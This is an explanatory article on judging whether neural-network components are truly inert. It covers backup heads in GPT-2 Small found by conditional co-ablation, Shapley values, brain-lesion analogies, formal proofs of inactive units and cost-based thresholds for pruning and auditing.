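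Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The main steps are:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Duplicate-token heads look back from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads find the same place by a different route, with the help of previous-token heads, which record at each word what the word before it was.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
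3. Name-mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9. Two negative name movers instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. To their surprise, the right name's lead fell by only 5%. Other heads were now contributing directly to the answer, and the researchers labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four behave much like the original name movers. Of the other four, two attend to both names equally and copy both, one mainly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. So at least half of the backups look more like degenerate partners than spare copies.

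*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the removals with zero ablation, on sentences where the right name's lead was 2.57 logits.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

A joint ablation reveals redundancy only if the set includes enough of the components that can compensate for one another. Removing all eleven together had an effect almost twice the sum of their separate effects, whereas for random sets of the same size the joint effect roughly equaled the sum. Neither smaller group showed any sign of redundancy when removed alone. A researcher who suspected that the three name movers compensate for one another, and removed only those three, would have found an effect slightly smaller than the sum and might have dropped the idea.

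The backups are also only part of the explanation. In the intact model, the name movers directly contributed 2.52 logits to the lead. After their removal, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The contribution of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a slightly larger gain of 1.16. Some of that gain probably came from the negative name movers reducing the lead by less than before. With all eleven heads gone, the right name still led by about 1.27 logits, so other components must also have contributed to the lead.

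Comparing a circuit's performance with the full model's is a common check, but it would not have exposed a missing backup. A smaller circuit with neither the backups nor the negative name movers came within about 0.1 logits of the full model's lead, while the 26-head circuit fell 0.46 short. The MLP layers also showed some redundancy. The model still did well when Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP layer except the first, but it could not do the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first.

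### Removing the main heads first

*Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this discovery into a method. The researcher supplies a set S of main components and gives every other component u a score:

score(u) = E(removing u after S) − E(removing u from the intact model)

E measures how much a removal changes the output. For each prompt, it is the variance of the logit changes across all candidate tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. This ignores any equal shift in all the logits, since that leaves the probabilities unchanged. A backup should score high because it matters more once S is gone. A useless component should score near zero, and so should one that matters equally with or without S.

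The paper proves that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can be insufficient. Let q be 1 while the main set is working and 0 after its removal. Component b is a backup, and n is a component whose output nothing reads. Both output 1, and the signal for the right answer is

signal = q + (1 − q) · b

| State | Signal | Signal without b | Signal without n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (q = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
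| Main set removed (q = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the intact state, b and n have the same output, and removing either changes nothing. Adjusting either slightly also changes nothing, because b is multiplied by zero. A score based only on those three measurements therefore cannot be used to distinguish a vital backup from a useless component.

The proof covers only a perfectly dormant backup and those three measurements, so the intact model may still contain clues. In GPT-2 Small, the known backups tend to produce larger or smaller outputs on the same sentences as the name movers do, and they attend to the right name more than other heads do. Both clues identify the backups well, but the researcher needs to know which heads to compare them with or which kind of attention to look for.

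To test the method, the researchers ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked where the eight backups placed. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. An AUC of 1 means every backup ranks above every non-backup, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
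| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Removing each head after the name movers, without subtracting its earlier effect | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Even with an AUC of 0.941, the ranking placed only four of the eight backups in the top eight and about six in the top 20. There are 133 other heads, so a few dozen can rank above one backup and the AUC will still be high.

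The labels also bias the test towards the method, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. The researchers therefore used only the intact model to choose a second set of five dormant heads, based on their attention, copying behaviour and small direct contribution. The method's AUC on this set was 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

Other controls tested whether any damage of similar severity would activate the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and shift in the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40. Holding normalisation fixed raised the AUC for the real name movers to 0.983, so rescaling did not create the result. The researchers also removed the name movers while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their normal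 outputs to stop them responding. This reduced performance by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random figure varied a lot. The backups' response grew steadily as the researchers weakened the name movers, which fits the idea in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the response begins before a component fails completely.

The biggest difficulty is that the researcher must already know at least part of the main set. One name mover was enough to reach an AUC of 0.94, but adding four irrelevant heads to the correct three lowered it to 0.74, and starting from the circuit's induction heads gave 0.36. A head that backs up an unknown circuit would still look useless. The evidence is also weaker outside this circuit. In 12 further tests, covering four groups of heads in GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it provided was positive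 in 11 but averaged only 0.12.

### Heads that matter in combination

Many researchers study heads by activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt. They can put a corrupted output into a normal run and see how much performance falls, or put a normal output into a corrupted run and see how much performance recovers. If a head's contribution didn't depend on the rest of the model, the fall and the recovery would be equal.

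*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of corrupting and restoring the output of every head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 pairs of IOI sentences. For name mover 9.9, corrupting its output in a normal run caused a loss of 0.29 logits, while restoring its output in a corrupted run caused a gain of 2.58. The difference of about −2.28 is an interaction effect. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th of the 144 heads in the restoring test, but between 15th and 128th in the corrupting test.

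The restoring test misses other heads. The corrupting test put all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads among the top 26, but in the restoring test eight of them fell below that level. These heads detect a repeated name, which the corrupted sentences lack. Restoring one head's output also has little effect if the heads that use it still receive corrupted information. If a head looks idle in one test, researchers should therefore run the other before treating it as possibly inert.

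A component that looks idle in both tests could still be a backup. Head 10.2 had an effect of only 0.05 in the corrupting test, and its interaction with the rest of the model was also small. After Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers, its effect rose to 0.31. Head 11.2's contribution changed from −0.36 logits to +0.24.

Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by the size of their direct effect after the name movers were removed, without requiring that this effect had grown, so heads that had been contributing all along could qualify. These three may be better described as weaker name movers. If so, a method that looks for growth should rank them lower, which might partly explain why conditional co-ablation put only half of the labelled backups in its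 top eight.

The same experiments produced something close to the Sprague effect. Corrupting the circuit's 26 heads together lowered the right name's lead by 4.75 logits, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the circuit alone lowered the lead more on 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. The other 118 heads added 1.44 logits to the lead while the circuit was working, but pushed the model towards the wrong name once the circuit was corrupted. Corrupting them as well raised the lead by 1.08 logits.

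In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) chose a smaller group of ten heads from the circuit and measured performance for all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of present and absent heads. They could then calculate what each head contributed alongside every combination of the other nine.

| Head | Contribution measured on its own | Largest contribution in any combination |
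|---|---|---|
| 10.0 (name mover) | −0.24 | 0.78 |
| 9.9 (name mover) | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| 4.11 (previous-token) | −0.02 | 0.44 |

All three looked useless or slightly harmful on their own. The right-hand column gives the largest of 512 values, so chance could have inflated it somewhat, but one such combination is enough to refute the claim that a component is inert. The clearest redundancy was between a duplicate-token head and an induction head. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' account, in which the two kinds of head detect the repeated name in different ways. It is a good example of degeneracy in a network.

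### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to summarise a component's contribution when it depends on which others are present. If components are added to an empty network one at a time, each addition can change performance. A component's Shapley value is the change from adding it, averaged over all possible orders of adding the components.

For the two switches in the OR example, there are two orders:

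| Order | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1 | 0 |
| b, then a | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Each switch gets half of the credit, even though removing either one alone changed nothing. Shapley values always add up to the performance of the full network minus its performance with all components removed, and interchangeable components get equal values. A component that makes no difference in any combination gets zero.

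A component can have a Shapley value of zero and still affect performance. Suppose that component c raises performance by 1 when b is present and lowers it by 1 when b is absent. Its average contribution is zero, although it always makes a difference. A clearly nonzero value is therefore good evidence that a component matters somewhere, but a researcher who finds a value near zero should check the individual contributions that were averaged. Shapley values also don't show how components work together. If the lamp needed both switches instead of just one, each switch would still get a half.

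Fakhar and Hilgetag compared Shapley values with single lesions in a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had designed the network, which received 12 numbers describing the screen and chose between six actions. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. They lesioned every neuron and every connection one at a time. There were too many combinations to test, so they then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings of the components.

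Removing neuron 0 alone barely changed the score, although its Shapley value was the highest of any neuron. The single connection whose removal did the most damage ran from neuron 0 back to itself. Cutting that connection was therefore worse than removing the whole neuron, which also removes the connection. A likely reason is that another connection into neuron 0 was harmful, according to the Shapley analysis. Cutting the self-connection leaves the harmful input in place, while removing the neuron removes both. Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a handful of pairs in which a second lesion restored performance, as in the Sprague effect.

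Like neuron 0, an attention head or a layer could contain one part that helps and another that harms. Ablating the whole component removes both, so it could look idle even though removing either part alone would have an effect.

### What exhaustive testing would cost

The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives the time needed to remove each head once from several models, using 48 prompts and a single graphics processor. At the same speed, larger sets would take roughly as long as this:

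| Sets tested | GPT-2 Small (144 heads) | Llama-3.1-8B (1,024 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 3 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Pairs | 3.5 minutes | 26 hours |
| Triples | 2.7 hours | 1 year |

Testing all pairs of heads is therefore realistic for small and medium models, at least on one narrow task. But testing pairs is not enough if three components can each do the job, because removing any two leaves the third. GPT-2 Small has about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of eleven heads, so trying every set of that size to find the name movers and their backups would take around six million years.

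Removing components in pairs may reveal much of the redundancy. A version of conditional co-ablation that used only the interactions between each candidate and one name mover at a time reached an AUC of 0.927, almost as high as the full score's. But it needed twice as many runs, and the result comes from only one circuit.

### Choosing which sets to remove

If many components look idle, the quickest first test is to remove them all at once. If the model still performs well, an engineer who wants to prune them has most of the evidence needed. If it doesn't, a researcher can look for components that compensate for each other by halving the group. Suppose that removing 64 idle-looking heads together causes a deficit, but removing either half alone does not. Then at least one head in each half must be involved. The researcher can keep the first half removed and search the second by repeated halving,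 which takes five tests to get down to one head. Keeping that head removed and searching the first half takes another five. If the deficit comes from losing a single redundant pair, this finds it in 13 tests, including the first three, whereas testing every pair would take 2,016. With several overlapping pairs, or components that interfere with one another, the search takes longer and can fail.

Halving can't find a head whose partner is outside the group. The backups in GPT-2 Small, for example, compensate for heads that didn't look idle. To find such heads, a researcher can remove the main components of the model's known circuits, one circuit at a time, and measure the idle-looking components again after each removal. The number of tests grows with the number of circuits instead of the number of pairs.

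When the main components are unknown, heads that attend to the same tokens, or whose outputs rise and fall together, are possible partners worth removing together. But degenerate partners may share neither property, so it also makes sense to group components by where their outputs go. For example, duplicate-token and induction heads attend to different words, but both send their output to the S-inhibition heads.

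An automated search should supplement these educated guesses. Wang and colleagues tested whether removing heads affected their circuit and the full model in the same way. When they removed random sets of heads, or all the heads with one role, the two gave similar results, so tests based only on known roles would have made the circuit look complete. They then built sets one head at a time, each time choosing a head that widened the gap between the circuit and the model, and found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original lead. Most of these sets mixed heads with different roles, and they could not say what the sets had in common.

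A search through thousands of sets will also find some large effects by chance, so the researcher should measure the chosen set again on new prompts. The random controls should match that set in size, in how the heads are spread across layers and, if possible, in how much removing them shifts the output. Otherwise, a large joint effect may have the same kind of explanation as the monkeys' memory deficit, which came from damage to tissue next to the two structures under study.

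## Decide how far the brain record applies and when a null result is right

The brain cases show how an inference can go wrong. The same mistake can affect a claim about a network only if its cause also exists in networks. Networks share some of these causes, though not others such as months of healing, and they have a few of their own.

### What is easier in a network

A researcher can overwrite one attention head for a single run and restore it exactly for the next. They can also run the same text through intact and ablated copies of the model, so any difference between the outputs comes from the ablation. Researchers can do neither with a patient, and Genon and colleagues call lesion studies only quasi-experimental because investigators can't rule out causes that preceded the damage, such as unnoticed small strokes. The callosotomy patient BT, for instance, had no test results from before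 his operation.

The researcher can also record every component's output in both runs and see whether other components compensate. The weights stay fixed, so the network does not recover between the removal and the test.

Another advantage is that the researcher chooses what to remove. Stroke damage follows blood vessels, so areas that share an artery tend to die together. Suppose that damage to either half of area A eliminates some function and that area B plays no part in it. Suppose also that strokes destroy B only when they reach A, and always do so then.

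| Area | Damaged in 20 patients with the deficit | Damaged in 20 patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Front half of A | 10 | 0 |
| Back half of A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 0 |

B looks like the critical area, although it does nothing for this function. In a network, the researcher could remove B alone and see no effect.

*Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (Mah, Husain and colleagues, 2014) measured how far this problem distorts real studies, using scans from 581 stroke patients. For each of 90,469 positions in the brain, the researchers simulated a deficit that depended on that position alone, labelling every patient whose stroke had reached it as impaired. They then ran the standard analysis, which tests each position separately. The location it found was on average 15.7 millimetres from the true one, enough to put a function in the wrong lobe, and the errors tended to follow the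 branches of the arteries.

In another simulation, the deficit depended on damage to either of two areas that researchers had linked to spatial neglect, a failure to notice things on one side. The analysis pointed mostly to a third area, the superior temporal gyrus, which an earlier study of real patients had identified as the site responsible for neglect. Adding patients would not correct the error, because their strokes would follow the same arteries.

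Mah and colleagues recommended analysing all positions together, and this located both areas correctly in their examples. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* also found that such methods did better. But Moore, Rorden and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses*, got mixed results from 384,780 simulated analyses of 959 patients. Analysing positions together gave a better overall match to the true area, but testing them separately detected more of that area.

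The best remedy is therefore still in dispute, but the cause is clear. Nachev (2014), in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, attributes the problem mainly to the structure of the lesions, not to how the brain distributes its functions. Ablating components one at a time avoids this problem. Removing only runs of consecutive layers would reintroduce some of it, because neighbouring layers would usually be removed together.

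### What weakens the analogy

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, point out that the brain's language system evolved under severe limits on energy. This is a reason to doubt that a large area does nothing, and it was part of why Lopes and colleagues re-examined the rat's motor cortex. The same reasoning is much weaker for a network, because an engineer sets the number of heads before training begins and a useless head uses as much compute as a useful one. Inert parts should therefore be more common in networks than in brains.

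Brains also keep learning during an experiment, and a patient may find a new way to do a task during the test. A network with fixed weights can't learn this way, so the warnings about gradual recovery apply only if someone trains it further after the ablation.

Transformers also differ from brains in having a residual stream. Brain areas communicate through particular fibres, so anatomy suggests what an area might do and which areas might replace it. In a transformer, every later layer can read what any earlier layer wrote to the stream, so the wiring suggests less about what a layer does or which layers might replace it. Removing a layer also doesn't block the information from earlier layers, so a small effect is less surprising than it would be after destroying a whole stage of a brain pathway.

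The hardest difference to deal with is that a head or a neuron may not be a natural unit of function. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.02 to the right answer's lead, for a total lead of 2. A researcher who ignores changes smaller than 0.05 will judge every neuron inert, although together they supply the whole lead. The neurons aren't redundant, because none can replace another, and the interaction between any two is zero.

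Hu and colleagues give a similar example from the prefrontal cortex, where investigators could still read task information from population activity after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it. Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They also cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly stable during training while the components that carried it out changed. A correct null result for one head might therefore become wrong after more training, even if the model still solves the task in the same way.

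### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much good access to a system helps researchers understand it. They applied neuroscientists' methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles. They knew all its connections and could read the state of each of its 3,510 transistors at any moment. They also knew how the chip works, so they could check whether the methods revealed it.

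In their lesion experiment, they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to conclude that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that many programs use.

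The null results are just as easy to misread. Almost 45% of the transistors looked unnecessary, but the test covered three programs and recorded only whether each one started. Other programs use other instructions, and a game can start and then go wrong. Even with exact removal and complete recordings, the test was too narrow and its measure too crude to show that those transistors were unnecessary.

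Lesions may still be able to reveal how a chip works despite this result. Jonas and Kording tested the chip only while it ran whole games, and they say lesions might have been more informative if it had repeated a single mathematical operation. A researcher who suspected that some transistors handled addition could write a program that only adds and a matching program that doesn't add, then compare the effects of lesions on each.

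### Three ways to use the brain record in 2026

Fridriksson and colleagues want to use stroke data as an external standard for language models. They took a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts images, disturbed the weights one layer at a time, and had it name pictures and complete sentences from clinical tests. They classified its errors the same way as patients' errors, for example as related in meaning or similar in sound.

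They had also built statistical models that estimate the location of brain damage from a patient's errors, using data from 214 patients for naming and 184 for sentences. They entered the language model's errors into these statistical models to get a hypothetical brain lesion, then compared it with the average real lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The match was better than with random patients in 67.1% of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3% of 2,228 sentence conditions, but the correlation rose by an average of only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

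This test may be too easy to pass. The imaginary lesion and the five matched patients come from the same human data, and the same errors determine both. A made-up set of errors might also beat random patients, so a batch of made-up sets would be a useful control. Fridriksson and colleagues concede a related point, that the link they found between types of error and brain pathways may come from the patients' data. (Two of them have ownership interests in companies that hold patents on the method.)

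Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) compared symptoms directly in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one attention or MLP matrix at a time, in five models with about a billion parameters each. This gave 2,528 lesions and 112,426 outputs. They then used a language model to check these outputs and 6,000 texts from a database on aphasia (language loss after brain damage) for the same list of symptoms.

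| Symptom | Human texts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

In a smaller set checked by human experts, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, and none of 255 model texts did. Some of the repetition came from always choosing the most likely next token, but the broad difference between human and model texts did not depend on one symptom. However, Roll and colleagues found that some damaged models resembled certain kinds of aphasia more than others. A weak resemblance like this could produce above-chance matches like those Fridriksson and colleagues found, even if the overall patterns differ.

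The disagreement matters most for null results. Fridriksson and colleagues found that their model tolerated damage to its first five layers well, and suggest that early layers may be candidates for pruning if damaging them causes few deficits. Roll and colleagues found that early layers mattered most, while damage beyond about 70% of the depth caused almost no symptoms. The studies used different models, tests and kinds of damage, so both results could be right, but an engineer who assumed that either one applied to models in general could delete the wrong layers.

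Size also affects the result. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after removing a component from any single layer. When they damaged several layers at once, zeroing a quarter of the weights in one kind of MLP matrix caused repetition loops in 41% of outputs.

Hu and colleagues borrow neuroscience's reasoning instead of its data. One of their principles is to separate the information a system contains from the information it uses. In human vision, for example, investigators can decode an object's category from activity in many areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. This advice doesn't require brains and models to break down in the same way, so Roll and colleagues' results don't undermine it. However, Hu and colleagues report no new experiment that tests whether following it leads to fewer mistakes. Theirs still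 seems the safest of the three approaches for judging an idle-looking component, because a human lesion map can't show which parts of a transformer are spare.

### Proving that a unit never activates

Some components really are inert, and occasionally the weights prove it. Many networks contain units that compute

h = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the input, w the weights and b a constant called the bias. Suppose that a unit has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, with weights 2 and −3 and a bias of −2.5. The sum inside the brackets is largest when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, and even then it is only −0.5. The unit therefore outputs 0 on every permitted input.

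*Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) and *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) use such proofs to shrink networks without changing their output. The later paper calls these units "stably inactive".

A proof like this meets all the conditions in the definition of inertness. It covers the whole range of inputs, and removing the unit changes no measure of the output. The method of removal hardly matters, because replacing the unit's value with zero, its average or its value on any other input always gives 0. The states of the other components don't matter either if the unit receives the network's input directly. For a deeper unit, the proof must also cover any unusual values the unit might receive when earlier components are ablated.

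*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) considers units that are always on in a network that classifies photographs. If a unit's inputs, weights and bias can't be negative, w·x + b can't be negative. Taking the maximum with zero then does nothing, so an engineer can drop that step, although the unit itself still matters. Elsewhere in the work, the claim that certain units were always on was only a guess, so dropping the step could change the network's output. If the sum for one of those units is −0.2 and its outgoing weight is 3, the unit contributes 0 with the step and −0.6 without it.

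Proofs of this kind are harder to obtain for language models. Many use functions that are close to zero for negative sums but not exactly zero. Even with max(0, ·), the possible inputs cover a wide range. Normalisation limits the length of an input vector with d entries to about √d, so a unit is provably silent if

b < −√d · |w|

where |w| is the length of the weight vector, including normalisation's learned factors. With d = 768 and |w| = 0.5, the bias would have to be below about −13.9. A unit that falls short of this might still be silent on a million tokens of ordinary text, but then a rare trigger could activate it.

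### Testing every case

If there are few enough inputs, a researcher can simply try them all. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. The components compute:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise
- v₆ = 0

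The table shows what happens when a researcher removes components by setting them to 0.

| x₁, x₂ | Intact | Without v₆ | Without v₂ | Without v₂ and v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

v₆ is inert in the fullest sense. There are 64 combinations of present and absent components and four inputs, and v₆ makes no difference in any of the 256 cases. The pair v₂ and v₃ is different, because the network can do without both but not without just one. v₂ can even be part of a working mechanism, since v₂ and v₄ alone give the right output on every input.

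Some real tasks are also small enough to test on every input. A network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has only 10,000 possible inputs. Testing them all would show whether a component matters for that task in the intact network, but not whether it is a backup.

Images vary continuously, so nobody can test them all. Hadad and colleagues use verification software, which proves statements about whole regions of inputs. For several image models, they proved that a circuit's output stayed within a set tolerance of the full model's for every image within a small distance of chosen examples. They can also prove this for every replacement value that the inputs in a region could produce, so the result doesn't depend on which value is chosen. Circuits found by testing sample images could fail after tiny changes to those images. The proofs don't cover images outside the chosen regions.

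*Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats a circuit search on many random subsets of the data and labels each component "certified in", "certified out" or undecided. The method guarantees only that small edits to the data would not change the label, so a component that is certified out could still matter on inputs unlike those in the data. The undecided label is worth copying because it lets researchers avoid calling a component inert when the evidence is unclear.

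### When several kinds of removal agree

Without a proof, a null result is more convincing if different methods of removal all produce it. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) looks at first like a good example. It examined whether the attention heads in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells, capture how genes regulate one another.

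The test used 280 genes whose activity experimenters had reduced in human cells. Kendiukhov used attention between genes to predict which other genes would change, and scored the predictions by AUC. Kendiukhov also ranked the 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links.

| Intervention | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Zeroing the top 5 or top 10 heads | 0.704 |
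| Zeroing the top 50 heads | 0.701 |
| Making attention uniform in the top 5 heads | 0.704 |
| Making attention uniform in the top 10 heads | 0.703 |
| Removing MLP output in layer 15, or in layers 13 to 15 | 0.704 |
| Zeroing 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| Removing MLP output in layer 8 | 0.699 |

None of the changes in the first six rows was statistically significant, but the last two interventions lowered the score significantly. Kendiukhov confirmed that the removals had taken effect by checking that they altered the model's internal states, and attributes the null results to redundancy spread across the network.

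Some of these null results have a simpler explanation. The score appears to come from the attention weights in layer 13, since that layer's ordinary score is also 0.704 and the paper lists ablated attention as the basis of the ablation scores. If so, removing MLP output in layers 13 to 15 could not have changed the score, because those outputs come after layer 13's attention. Zeroing all the heads in layer 14 also left the score exactly the same, as expected if it comes from layer 13. Removing MLP output in layer 8, which comes before layer 13, did have an effect.

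The top-ranked heads were not inert either, since removing them changed the model's logits 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. At most, the results show that these heads were unnecessary for one score. That score was a weak test, because a gene's natural variability, which requires no model, predicted the changes with an AUC of 0.881. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the procedure has no decisive positive control to show that it can detect known regulatory structure.

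If several removal methods all give a null result, a poor replacement value is unlikely to be the reason. But they could all miss an effect if they rely on the same unsuitable measure. In that case, a researcher could repeat the removals and score the model's final predictions, which depend on every layer.

### "It might matter somewhere"

A critic can object to almost any null result that the component might matter on some other input. This is false for v₆ and for units that provably never activate. It is true for most components, but it doesn't help us decide what to do, because it applies equally to a head that nobody has tested and to one that has looked idle in every test.

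A better approach is to compare the remaining doubt with the cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that the component matters for the intended use, B the benefit of treating it as inert, and L the loss if that turns out to be wrong. Treating it as inert is worthwhile if

p < B / L

Suppose an engineer gains 1 unit by deleting a head and loses 20 if the deletion causes trouble. The engineer can accept up to a 5% chance of trouble. An auditor who gains 1 unit by skipping the same head, but could lose 100,000 by missing a backdoor, needs the chance of missing one to be below 0.001%. Nobody can calculate these chances exactly, but the two thresholds are so far apart that the same evidence can be enough for the engineer and not for the auditor.

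Lesion researchers face a similar choice. In their 2026 simulations, Moore and colleagues found that a lenient statistical correction recovered the largest share of the true area, while a stricter one matched that area best overall. They advise choosing a method based on whether missing a real area or including a false one would harm the study more.

For pruning, it should be enough that the network passes an equivalence test on realistic inputs with all the selected heads removed together. If someone then objects that one of the heads might matter, it is reasonable to ask which input, measure or change to the network could show it. Unlike a surgeon, the engineer can also keep what was removed and restore it if a problem appears, which reduces L.

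To explain how a model works, a researcher also needs to look for backups, for instance by conditional co-ablation, and to say which circuits the search covered. An auditor will rarely have enough evidence to call a component harmless on every input, so deleting it may be easier than proving it inert. A deleted component can no longer act on rare inputs, but the auditor still needs to test the smaller model directly, because the component may have been suppressing another one.
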